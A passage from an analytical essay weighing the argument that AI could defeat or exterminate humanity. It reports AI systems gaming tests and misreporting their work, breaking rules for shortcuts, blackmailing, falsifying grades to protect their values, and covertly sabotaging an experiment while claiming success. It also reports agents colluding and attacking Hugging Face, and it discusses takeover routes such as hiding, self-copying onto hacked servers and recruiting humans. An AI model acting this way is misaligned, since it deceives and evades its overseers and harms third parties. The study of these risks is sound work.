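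If the model was acting out a story, the blackmail is weak evidence for the incentive premise, which concerns an AI's own goals. A proponent could correctly answer that a machine imitating a murderous computer is no safer than one acting for its own reasons. But imitation is a different danger, and developers seem able to reduce it by changing a model's training data. The finding also doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, since the computers in the stories usually have reasons for what they do.

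heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. That is a large improvement, but Kutasov and colleagues warn against relying on a score that training has targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

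Other companies' models now do better on the old scenarios too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test. The models refused the espionage. In the blackmail test, most answers either were refusals or reached the length limit while the model seemed to be refusing. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

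*Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), is the most careful attempt to deal with these problems. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbade. In one job, a team's cloud budget was running out. The model could reduce the team's use of the service and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it could save a machine-learning run from a cost-cutting shutdown by exporting the results or by disabling the cost controls.

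The prompts did not mention the shortcuts, so agents had to discover them in the files and tools. The basic version of each job contained no threat to replace the model. The researchers ran eight versions of each job three times on every model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

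The differences between versions are more informative than the average:

| Change to the job | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot work | +15.7 |
| The rules allow the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt calls the task critical | 0.0 |
| The prompt adds an existential threat to a critical task | −0.5 |
| The shortcut is allowed but no longer useful | −7.6 |

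In the first five rows, the shortcut would help with the job and is either forbidden or permitted. In the last row, both shortcuts are permitted but only one helps. Agents were much less likely to take the one that doesn't help, as the incentive premise would predict, but neither shortcut breaks a rule. The evidence that agents will break rules for their goals comes mainly from the first row, where the rate rose from about 2% to 18% when nothing else would finish the job.

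Confusion doesn't seem to explain most of these cases. The researchers judged that 83 of the 86 were real shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before acting. Only 11 of the 1,680 runs showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, although a model could suspect one without writing that it did.

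Some agents also gave misleading reports. One Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. The researchers don't conclude that the model meant to deceive anyone, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. When the official procedure failed in the budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

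These results support a modest version of the premise. Some models will break a rule because doing so is useful, especially when they can't succeed otherwise. Even then, they stayed within the rules about four times out of five. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a policy reminder reduced rule-breaking from 13 of 18 runs to 4. A proponent would add that these were small tasks, and that an AI with a lasting goal would meet many more obstacles.

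### Does training make it worse?

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for results. Many people expect it to strengthen instrumental behaviour, because a model trained this way should eventually find that avoiding shutdown helps it get those results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on sixteen saved versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model's reinforcement learning used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

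Each version answered the same 76 questions, and a second model judged whether the answers expressed ideas such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share that did so was 25% before the model learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, and 38% afterwards. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the final version. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped giving such answers to 13 questions and started giving them to 3 others. A larger model in the same family started at 36% and ended at 22%.

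This evidence against a steady rise is not strong. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers overall, and on 55% at the peak. The questions measure what a model writes, not what it would do with tools. The tests also limited answer length, so a version that reasoned for longer might have run out of space before writing anything that counted.

The kind of training also matters. Money, allies and staying switched on do little to help a model solve an equation, but they might help it much more if its task were to run a company for a year. A study of maths and coding problems can't show what rewarding a model for work like running a company would do.

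### Protecting its values

Another of Bostrom's instrumental goals is to keep one's current goals unchanged. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found behaviour much like this when they asked models to grade other models.

They used 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, for example because complying would have helped build a mass-surveillance system. The grader had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. But they also told the grader in the prompt that a "no" would serve as a negative example, to discourage future models from refusing in this way.

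Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer in 85.6% of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would discourage such refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The records and the correct answer stayed the same, so the graders were responding to the consequences of their answers. Some graders' reasoning made this explicit.

This is better evidence of acting for a purpose than the blackmail test, because reversing the consequence mostly removed the behaviour. It doesn't show that the models had harmful goals, since they were protecting objections to surveillance and to causing AIs distress, and many people would share the first. But developers would find it harder to correct a bad value if a model falsified the grades they used to find it.

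A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's false answers to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a grade. Models from other companies rarely gave the false answer, but the researchers had chosen cases that bear on Claude models' values, so the comparison isn't fair.

In another scenario, a research team planned to train away a model's ability to report on its own states, and the AI agent running the experiment had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, interfered in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of them it did so secretly, usually while telling the team that everything had gone well. In the run reported in most detail, it had reasoned that open resistance would fail. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although many interfered openly.

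The researchers were looking for bad behaviour and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it was slightly more likely to sabotage the experiment secretly in those runs. The result shows that a current model can object, lose the argument and then quietly get its way. It doesn't give a rate for ordinary use. (The same study found models that helped a fictional company founder to hide a suspicious payment from investors. That was obedience to a dishonest user, so it is not evidence for the incentive premise.)

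### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and came to a different view. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

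The agents soon had a way to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks. But they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their work, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

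This meets most of the conditions for good evidence. The agents had the ordinary goal of getting a passing score, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. They also sought information, help and freedom from oversight because these would improve their scores, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

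But the agents' task was to break into software. An agent that attacks the wrong target during a hacking test is less surprising than one that does so while preparing a tax return. The agents' goal was also narrow, and the investigators found no need to assume that they wanted lasting power or were hostile to people.

Their cooperation fits the simplest version of the theory less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that. However, hundreds of agents cooperated readily, which is a bad sign for anyone relying on AIs to keep one another in check.

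The investigators acknowledge limits to their work. Some of the communication was missing, and there was so much of it that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators say they noted any important removals.

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It also reports that Stuart Russell, who had warned about badly specified goals long before the incident, counted it among several significant losses of control. Both descriptions could be right. In the standard argument, human deaths are also largely a by-product of goals that have nothing to do with people.

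### What the other incidents add

Similar incidents have involved models from companies other than OpenAI. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists two from 2026 in which badly configured tests gave agents internet access. Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations, and a Gemini model got into those of three companies. A list like this gives little evidence about why each agent acted as it did.

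In September, OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework. The first batch covered six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, and it had taken months to discover or disclose them. These reports show that monitoring can miss serious misbehaviour for a long time, but not how common it is, which would require a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

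Not every incident looks like a means to a goal. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI thought the behaviour might come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but was not sure. If so, the scripts were an unintended effect of a safety measure, and the agent had not worked out that secret copies would help it.

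The clearest link with the experiments is an October incident in which the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account based on press reports, says about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the real maths test, and some posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

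Nobody had told these agents to attack a website, but their instructions pushed them to keep going after every honest method had failed. The July agents often had impossible tasks too, and in *Instrumental Choices* a blocked procedure had the largest effect on rule-breaking. In all three cases, agents were most likely to do harm when they could not succeed honestly. Developers can remove some of that pressure by letting an agent report failure without penalty. This would help less with an AI that pursued a goal of its own, because honestly reporting failure would not achieve that goal.

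## What would let a moderately superhuman AI defeat humanity?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could break into a company, but they could not have overpowered a government. According to the ease premise, an AI only somewhat better than the best humans could overpower one. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, goes further, arguing that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He sets aside why they would want to. Here too, "defeat" includes containing people as well as killing them.

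According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity.

### Speed

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the extinction argument, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. An AI's advantage in thinking speed would be smaller, because producing a single word takes a vast number of switches. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that a powerful future model would run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At the top of that range, an AI would do a year's thinking in under four days. If governments took a month to agree on a response, the AI would have the equivalent of eight years to plan its next move.

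The rest of the world would not speed up to match. Amodei notes that the AI might have to wait for physical processes or other software to respond.

AIs are also easier to enlarge than brains. MIRI observes that the human birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. It adds that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year, and it doubts that AI will stay at the level of the best scientists for long. Go is a favourable example, since a program can play itself millions of times and each game has a clear winner, while nobody can practise taking over a country that way.

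### How many copies?

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many, using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that such an AI arrives around 2036. In his estimate, training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The same amount of computation could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each.

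Three hundred million copies of the AI would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. Because the copies wouldn't sleep, they could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. They would therefore put in the hours of 1.3 billion employees.

The result depends heavily on two guesses. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the framework's central estimate, and that training uses ten times its central estimate of the computing power available in 2036. With both central estimates, the same division gives about three million copies. He expects more copies if human-level AI takes longer to arrive, because training it would then have used more computers.

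The reverse is also true, and some developers now expect such an AI well before 2036. Amodei says that computers of the size projected for training AI in about 2027 could run millions of copies, compared with hundreds of millions in the other estimate. But a million copies thinking 100 times as fast as people would do as much thinking as 100 million people, so the two estimates are closer in total thinking than in number of copies.

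The number of copies could also grow quickly. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), combines three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these multiply effective computing power by a little over 11 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive, for every one they can run today. Genewein and colleagues warn that the trends may slow, that more advanced AIs may need much more computing power per copy, and that developers may use much of the growth for research.

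Copies of one model would start with the same knowledge and probably much the same goals, so they would waste less effort on rivalry than most human organisations do. They would also share weaknesses, so a forged message that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest, and developers who caught one copy misbehaving could study it to predict the others' behaviour.

### Money, helpers and somewhere to hide

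A company could stop even 300 million AI copies running on its servers by shutting the servers down. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would first need a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They could earn money by trading or writing software, then pay, deceive or threaten people into renting buildings for them. Or they could break into the company's systems and make it look as though they were still doing their jobs.

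Once the AIs had weapons and powerful human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid doomed attacks and wait for a chance to rise together.

Running only a few human-level AIs might not prevent this. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world full of idle computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could copy itself onto hacked servers, then earn money to rent more.

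Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground, but supplying the electricity would be difficult. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and draws 700 watts. Even at full efficiency, 300 million of Karnofsky's copies would need 30 million of these chips and about 21 gigawatts, around two-thirds of Britain's average electricity demand. A million copies would need only about 70 megawatts, about what one large data centre uses. So AIs might be able to hide a population the size of a city, but with chips like these they could hardly hide one the size of the United States.

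### Would AIs keep one another in check?

Many companies and governments will have capable AIs, and rival AIs might restrain one another as rival armies do. Karnofsky finds this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new weapons. But if AIs in general have goals that people don't share and are willing to cooperate with one another, he doesn't think their number would protect people, because the relevant comparison is then between the combined strength of all the AIs and that of all the people.

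In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger considers two cases. In the first, one AI is strong enough to kill everyone by itself. He argues that other AIs that don't value human survival would have no reason to stop it and might help, since people are potential competitors and threats to them too. In the second, no AI is strong enough alone, and he expects several to join forces.

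His first case leaves out the risk to the other AIs. An AI that could overpower humanity might then overpower the other AIs too, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect a superintelligence to treat a rival as an urgent threat. The weaker AIs would have a reason to oppose it or warn people about it, unless they trusted it to give them a share.

The second case depends on trust among the conspirators. Suppose a plot needs twenty AIs, people reward informers, and each AI has a 5% chance of reporting the plot. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If all twenty are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 95%. For AIs from different companies, it would be somewhere in between, because developers use similar methods and much of the same training text. The agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one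 company, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether rival companies' AIs would conspire.

To inform on a plot, an AI also needs to believe that people will keep their promises and still be in charge afterwards. If it expected the plot to succeed, it would have little reason to side with people. So rivalry among AIs probably offers more protection early on, when a takeover is still likely to fail, than it would once people had fallen far behind.

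### Is thinking the bottleneck?

An AI with a decisive new technology wouldn't need hundreds of millions of copies of itself. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger believe the main obstacle to such a technology is thinking, not materials or experiments. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI with an ordinary channel to the outside world could work its way up to overwhelming power that didn't depend on human industry.

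Bensinger quotes Soares, who gives the example of molecular machines. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Soares thinks an AI that understood protein folding well enough could use ribosomes to start building tiny machines of almost any kind. It could hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work and pay them anonymously.

He also argues that more thinking can't always make up for worse thinking. He says he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. In his view, a small improvement in an AI's thinking could produce a sudden jump in what it can do, since someone who is 90% of the way to understanding a molecular machine may have nothing that works. Some technologies are like this, but others improve gradually. The Wright brothers' first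 powered flight, in 1903, covered only 120 feet, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic came sixteen years later. If decisive technologies also improve gradually, people would have time to notice and copy them.

Grace gives the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a counterexample. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. The project's spending supports her point, since more than 90% of the money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and less than 10% on developing and making the weapons.

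Faster thinking also helps less when other steps take time. Suppose thinking takes up four-fifths of a research project and experiments the rest. An AI that thought 100 times faster but ran the same experiments at the same speed would need about 21% of the original time, making the project about five times faster. Grace sketches a possible future in which science becomes extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine. She doesn't predict this, and she guesses that AI has a lot of room to outperform people in the areas that matter.

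Soares could reply that a better thinker needs fewer experiments, and that an AI would choose a technology that needs little material. Both replies are reasonable, and the second explains why his example is molecular machines instead of bombs. But nobody has shown that the machines he needs can be built this way. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to reshape matter at will with nanobots. The ease premise is more plausible if it doesn't depend on this technology.

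### Intelligence and power

Grace disputes the common argument that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent would therefore dominate humans. She thinks it misidentifies the source of human success. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can order drinks made on other continents. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people discovered and the institutions that let them work together.

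If Grace is right, an AI twice as clever as any human could afford a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but its technology wouldn't be twice as good. Much of that share might not go to the AI, since its owners would probably keep the money it earned. It might also be unable to own property or vote, and few people would trust it.

Grace adds that intelligence brings modest rewards among humans. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She uses chess ratings to argue that human ability covers a wide range, against the objection that humans are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may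 be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points.

Chess also shows why salaries may be the wrong comparison, since a modest lead in ability can decide a head-to-head contest. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%, though that lead may not be enough if the stronger player starts without a queen. Grace accepts that AIs could probably beat humans in head-to-head contests of this kind.

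In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that power is what matters. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, yet technology has made people far more powerful. AI could add to that power, so humans facing a rogue AI would have capable AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent AI systems from gaining much power by limiting what those systems may do and checking their work.

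Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of AI copies is a good answer to part of Grace's argument. She says that an AI shouldn't be expected to achieve what a whole society can unless it is on the scale of a society, but that many copies would be on that scale. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. So her point about collective success is a reason to doubt that a lone AI slightly better than a human could defeat humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large population of them could.

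The argument about access to power is harder to answer. An AI that runs on other people's computers and can't own anything starts from a weak position, however clever it is. But companies have strong commercial reasons to give AIs more access, and an AI that was good at hacking or persuasion could gain access that nobody meant to give it. So how well Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would work depends partly on how good AIs become at hacking and persuasion.

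### How capable are current systems?

No test measures whether an AI could defeat humanity, but several 2026 results cover skills it would need. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled human. Its estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which required 80% success, found that the horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months.

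METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in mid-2028, but only if it doubled seven more times at four-month intervals. The tasks are also mostly technical and clearly defined, and no opponent tries to stop the model. The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which isn't much use for a secret plan. An AI that had to complete five such tasks in a row at its first attempt would succeed only about 3% of the time.

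Hacking is further along. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take fuller control of it. (The AI also drafted repairs, so defenders benefit from the same skill.)

In September 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of the company's rules, this level is for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The public version of the model refuses advanced hacking requests.

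Superhuman persuasion would also make a takeover easier. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would have to rely more on money and threats to recruit human helpers. It would also have to stop people from consulting each other, since an officer asked to hand over a weapon can check with colleagues.

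MIRI expected early AIs to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, and current systems fit that description. AI has written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Yet the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that the AI agents helping them analyse it were often unreliable. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, whereas a plan for a new weapon is much harder to check without building it.

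METR's tests reveal little about tasks that would take a person more than two working days, and a takeover would presumably take much longer. No public result shows an AI running a secret project for months while capable people look for it, let alone doing so better than an intelligence agency could.

The largest gap is in physical work. No AI can yet mine copper, make chips and repair power stations without people. An AI could hire people to do these jobs, as Karnofsky suggests, but it would then depend on them for as long as the work lasted.

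## How hard is it to kill every human?

An AI could defeat humanity and still leave billions of people alive. For extinction, all 8.1 billion or so would have to die, on every continent, including those who had fled or hidden. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, says this may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

### RAND's search for a scenario

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous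 and spread out. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate.

The project examined only whether an AI could cause complete human extinction, not whether it would try. This makes it a fairly direct test of the ease premise. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but finding none in the three areas studied would not prove it.

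The RAND team judged nuclear weapons the least likely means of extinction. More than 12,000 warheads exist, and Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of them, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team considered three ways an AI might cause a nuclear war: a government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons itself. The team found that none of these could plausibly lead to extinction.

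This finding depends on how many weapons exist now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) agrees that a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, but considers it much more likely with arsenals many times larger. Such growth has happened before, when the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. An AI that wanted a larger arsenal would still have to get someone to build it, which would be slow and hard to hide.

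Disease was a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. His team judged that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill them. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or tell whether it was likely.

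Forecasters also think that an engineered pandemic would probably not kill everyone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses results from a forecasting tournament to calculate the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would end in extinction. The chance was 0.2% according to superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and 3.9% according to experts in the field. The tournament counted any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction, so these figures include some disasters from which Vermeer thinks humanity could recover. They also cover engineered pandemics in general, and one that a superhuman AI had planned and meant to follow up would presumably be worse than most.

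The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat but, as The Sociable reports, found it unclear how an AI would help bring it about. Whoever tried it would need a large industry and would have to hide its purpose from inspectors and many of its own workers.

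An AI could also combine several methods, so that no single one had to reach everyone. A small surviving population would be more vulnerable to natural disasters.

### Four things the AI would need

The RAND team concluded that any attempt would fail unless the AI had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
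- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

The objective could be an instrumental goal, as the incentive premise predicts. Control and persuasion are part of the problem of defeating humanity. Operating without human maintenance is a separate requirement, because an AI could have overwhelming power over people and still need some of them to keep it running.

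Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. So although he describes extinction as very hard to bring about, he says the idea that AI could do it is not absurd. He opposes halting AI development for this reason and prefers measures that would also help against other dangers, such as having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics.

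His team also concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of their three scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it. The three scenarios leave out other possibilities, such as death from the waste heat of a growing machine economy.

### A campaign instead of an attack

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known kinds of threat. Its main complaint is that RAND concentrated on the wrong step. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

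An AI could take control in a similar way, by showing its strength, destroying people's ability to resist and manipulating what they believe. Once in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. One reply below the post points out that such an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

A slow search that an AI can continue for centuries can be more likely to kill everyone than a single, very effective attack, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a disaster has left people in 1,000 isolated communities, and the AI makes a single attack that has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, ten communities survive on average, and the chance that none does is only about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose instead that the AI rules the world and has a 5% chance each year of finding and destroying any given community. After a century,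 about six are left. After two centuries, the chance that any are left is under 4%, provided nobody has founded new ones.

But the search works only if the AI stays in control for two centuries. So the chance of extinction by this route is the chance that an AI takes over, times the chance that it keeps control for long enough, times the chance that it then uses this control to kill everyone. (Whether it would want to is a separate question.) If the Observatory's argument is right, the last survivors are much less of an obstacle, and most of the difficulty is in taking over.

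The Observatory is right about this, although RAND did not assume that everything would depend on a single attack. RAND requires the AI to carry on without human support because it would need to take further action after society collapsed. The two disagree about who would be in charge by then. RAND mostly pictures the AI hunting down scattered survivors as its own support breaks down, while the Observatory pictures a population that has already surrendered.

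One reader of the reply objected that it changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study ways of causing extinction and never claimed that nuclear war would be bearable. Another wanted a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory's point about takeover doesn't require a new weapon, but it does require an account of how an AI would gain control of the whole world. The Dutch surrender is only a partial guide, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that could occupy its streets. Other countries fought on, and the occupation lasted five years.

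According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### Whose intention?

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman try to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it would happen. Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They sort possible disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each type with a story. Every disaster fits at least one type, and any that fits several goes under the earliest of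 them on the list.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, and solar panels replace farmland | Almost everyone |
| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a bigger attack | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease | Most people |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds | Most people or everyone |
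| The AI | AIs win a war with human allies, then replace all human workers | Everyone |

They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, a looser standard than extinction. Most of the stories stop once the great majority are dead, so they leave out killing the remaining survivors, the step that RAND found hardest. In the story where nobody intends to kill, for example, food production collapses because machines use the land more profitably. Hungry people protest, but they have no economic or political power left. This could certainly kill billions, but a few thousand people who lived by fishing on a remote coast might be left alone by the machine economy for a long time.

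Three of the five stories also involve humans who set out to kill other humans. Those three stories are reasons to fear AI, but they don't support the incentive premise.

The story in which the AI has the intention is closest to the standard argument. In it, a social media system has picked up something like a desire to survive from imitating human behaviour. It realises that people might switch it off, or die in a disaster and stop supplying its electricity. It bribes and frightens an employee of an AI company into handing over a more capable system, and together the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. Between a few percent and half of humanity sides with them, and much of the population dies in the war that follows.

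In the Observatory's sequence, the AIs keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while privately building enough robots to run an economy without people. They start killing people only when the robots are ready, using living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities that people can avoid, not as forecasts, and a story is not evidence that each step would succeed. But this one does show that AIs with human allies and enough time would not need a miraculous weapon.

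They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because it would be less abrupt. An AI with unlimited time could also end the species this way, without killing anyone. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8.1 billion would die out in 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

### The nanotechnology dispute

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario is faster. In *AGI Ruin*, an AI invents molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule, and kills everyone with microscopic robots that he called "diamondoid bacteria". He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so a real one might find a more effective method. This technology would overcome both of the main obstacles RAND identified, because it could reach isolated people and would give the AI its own industry.

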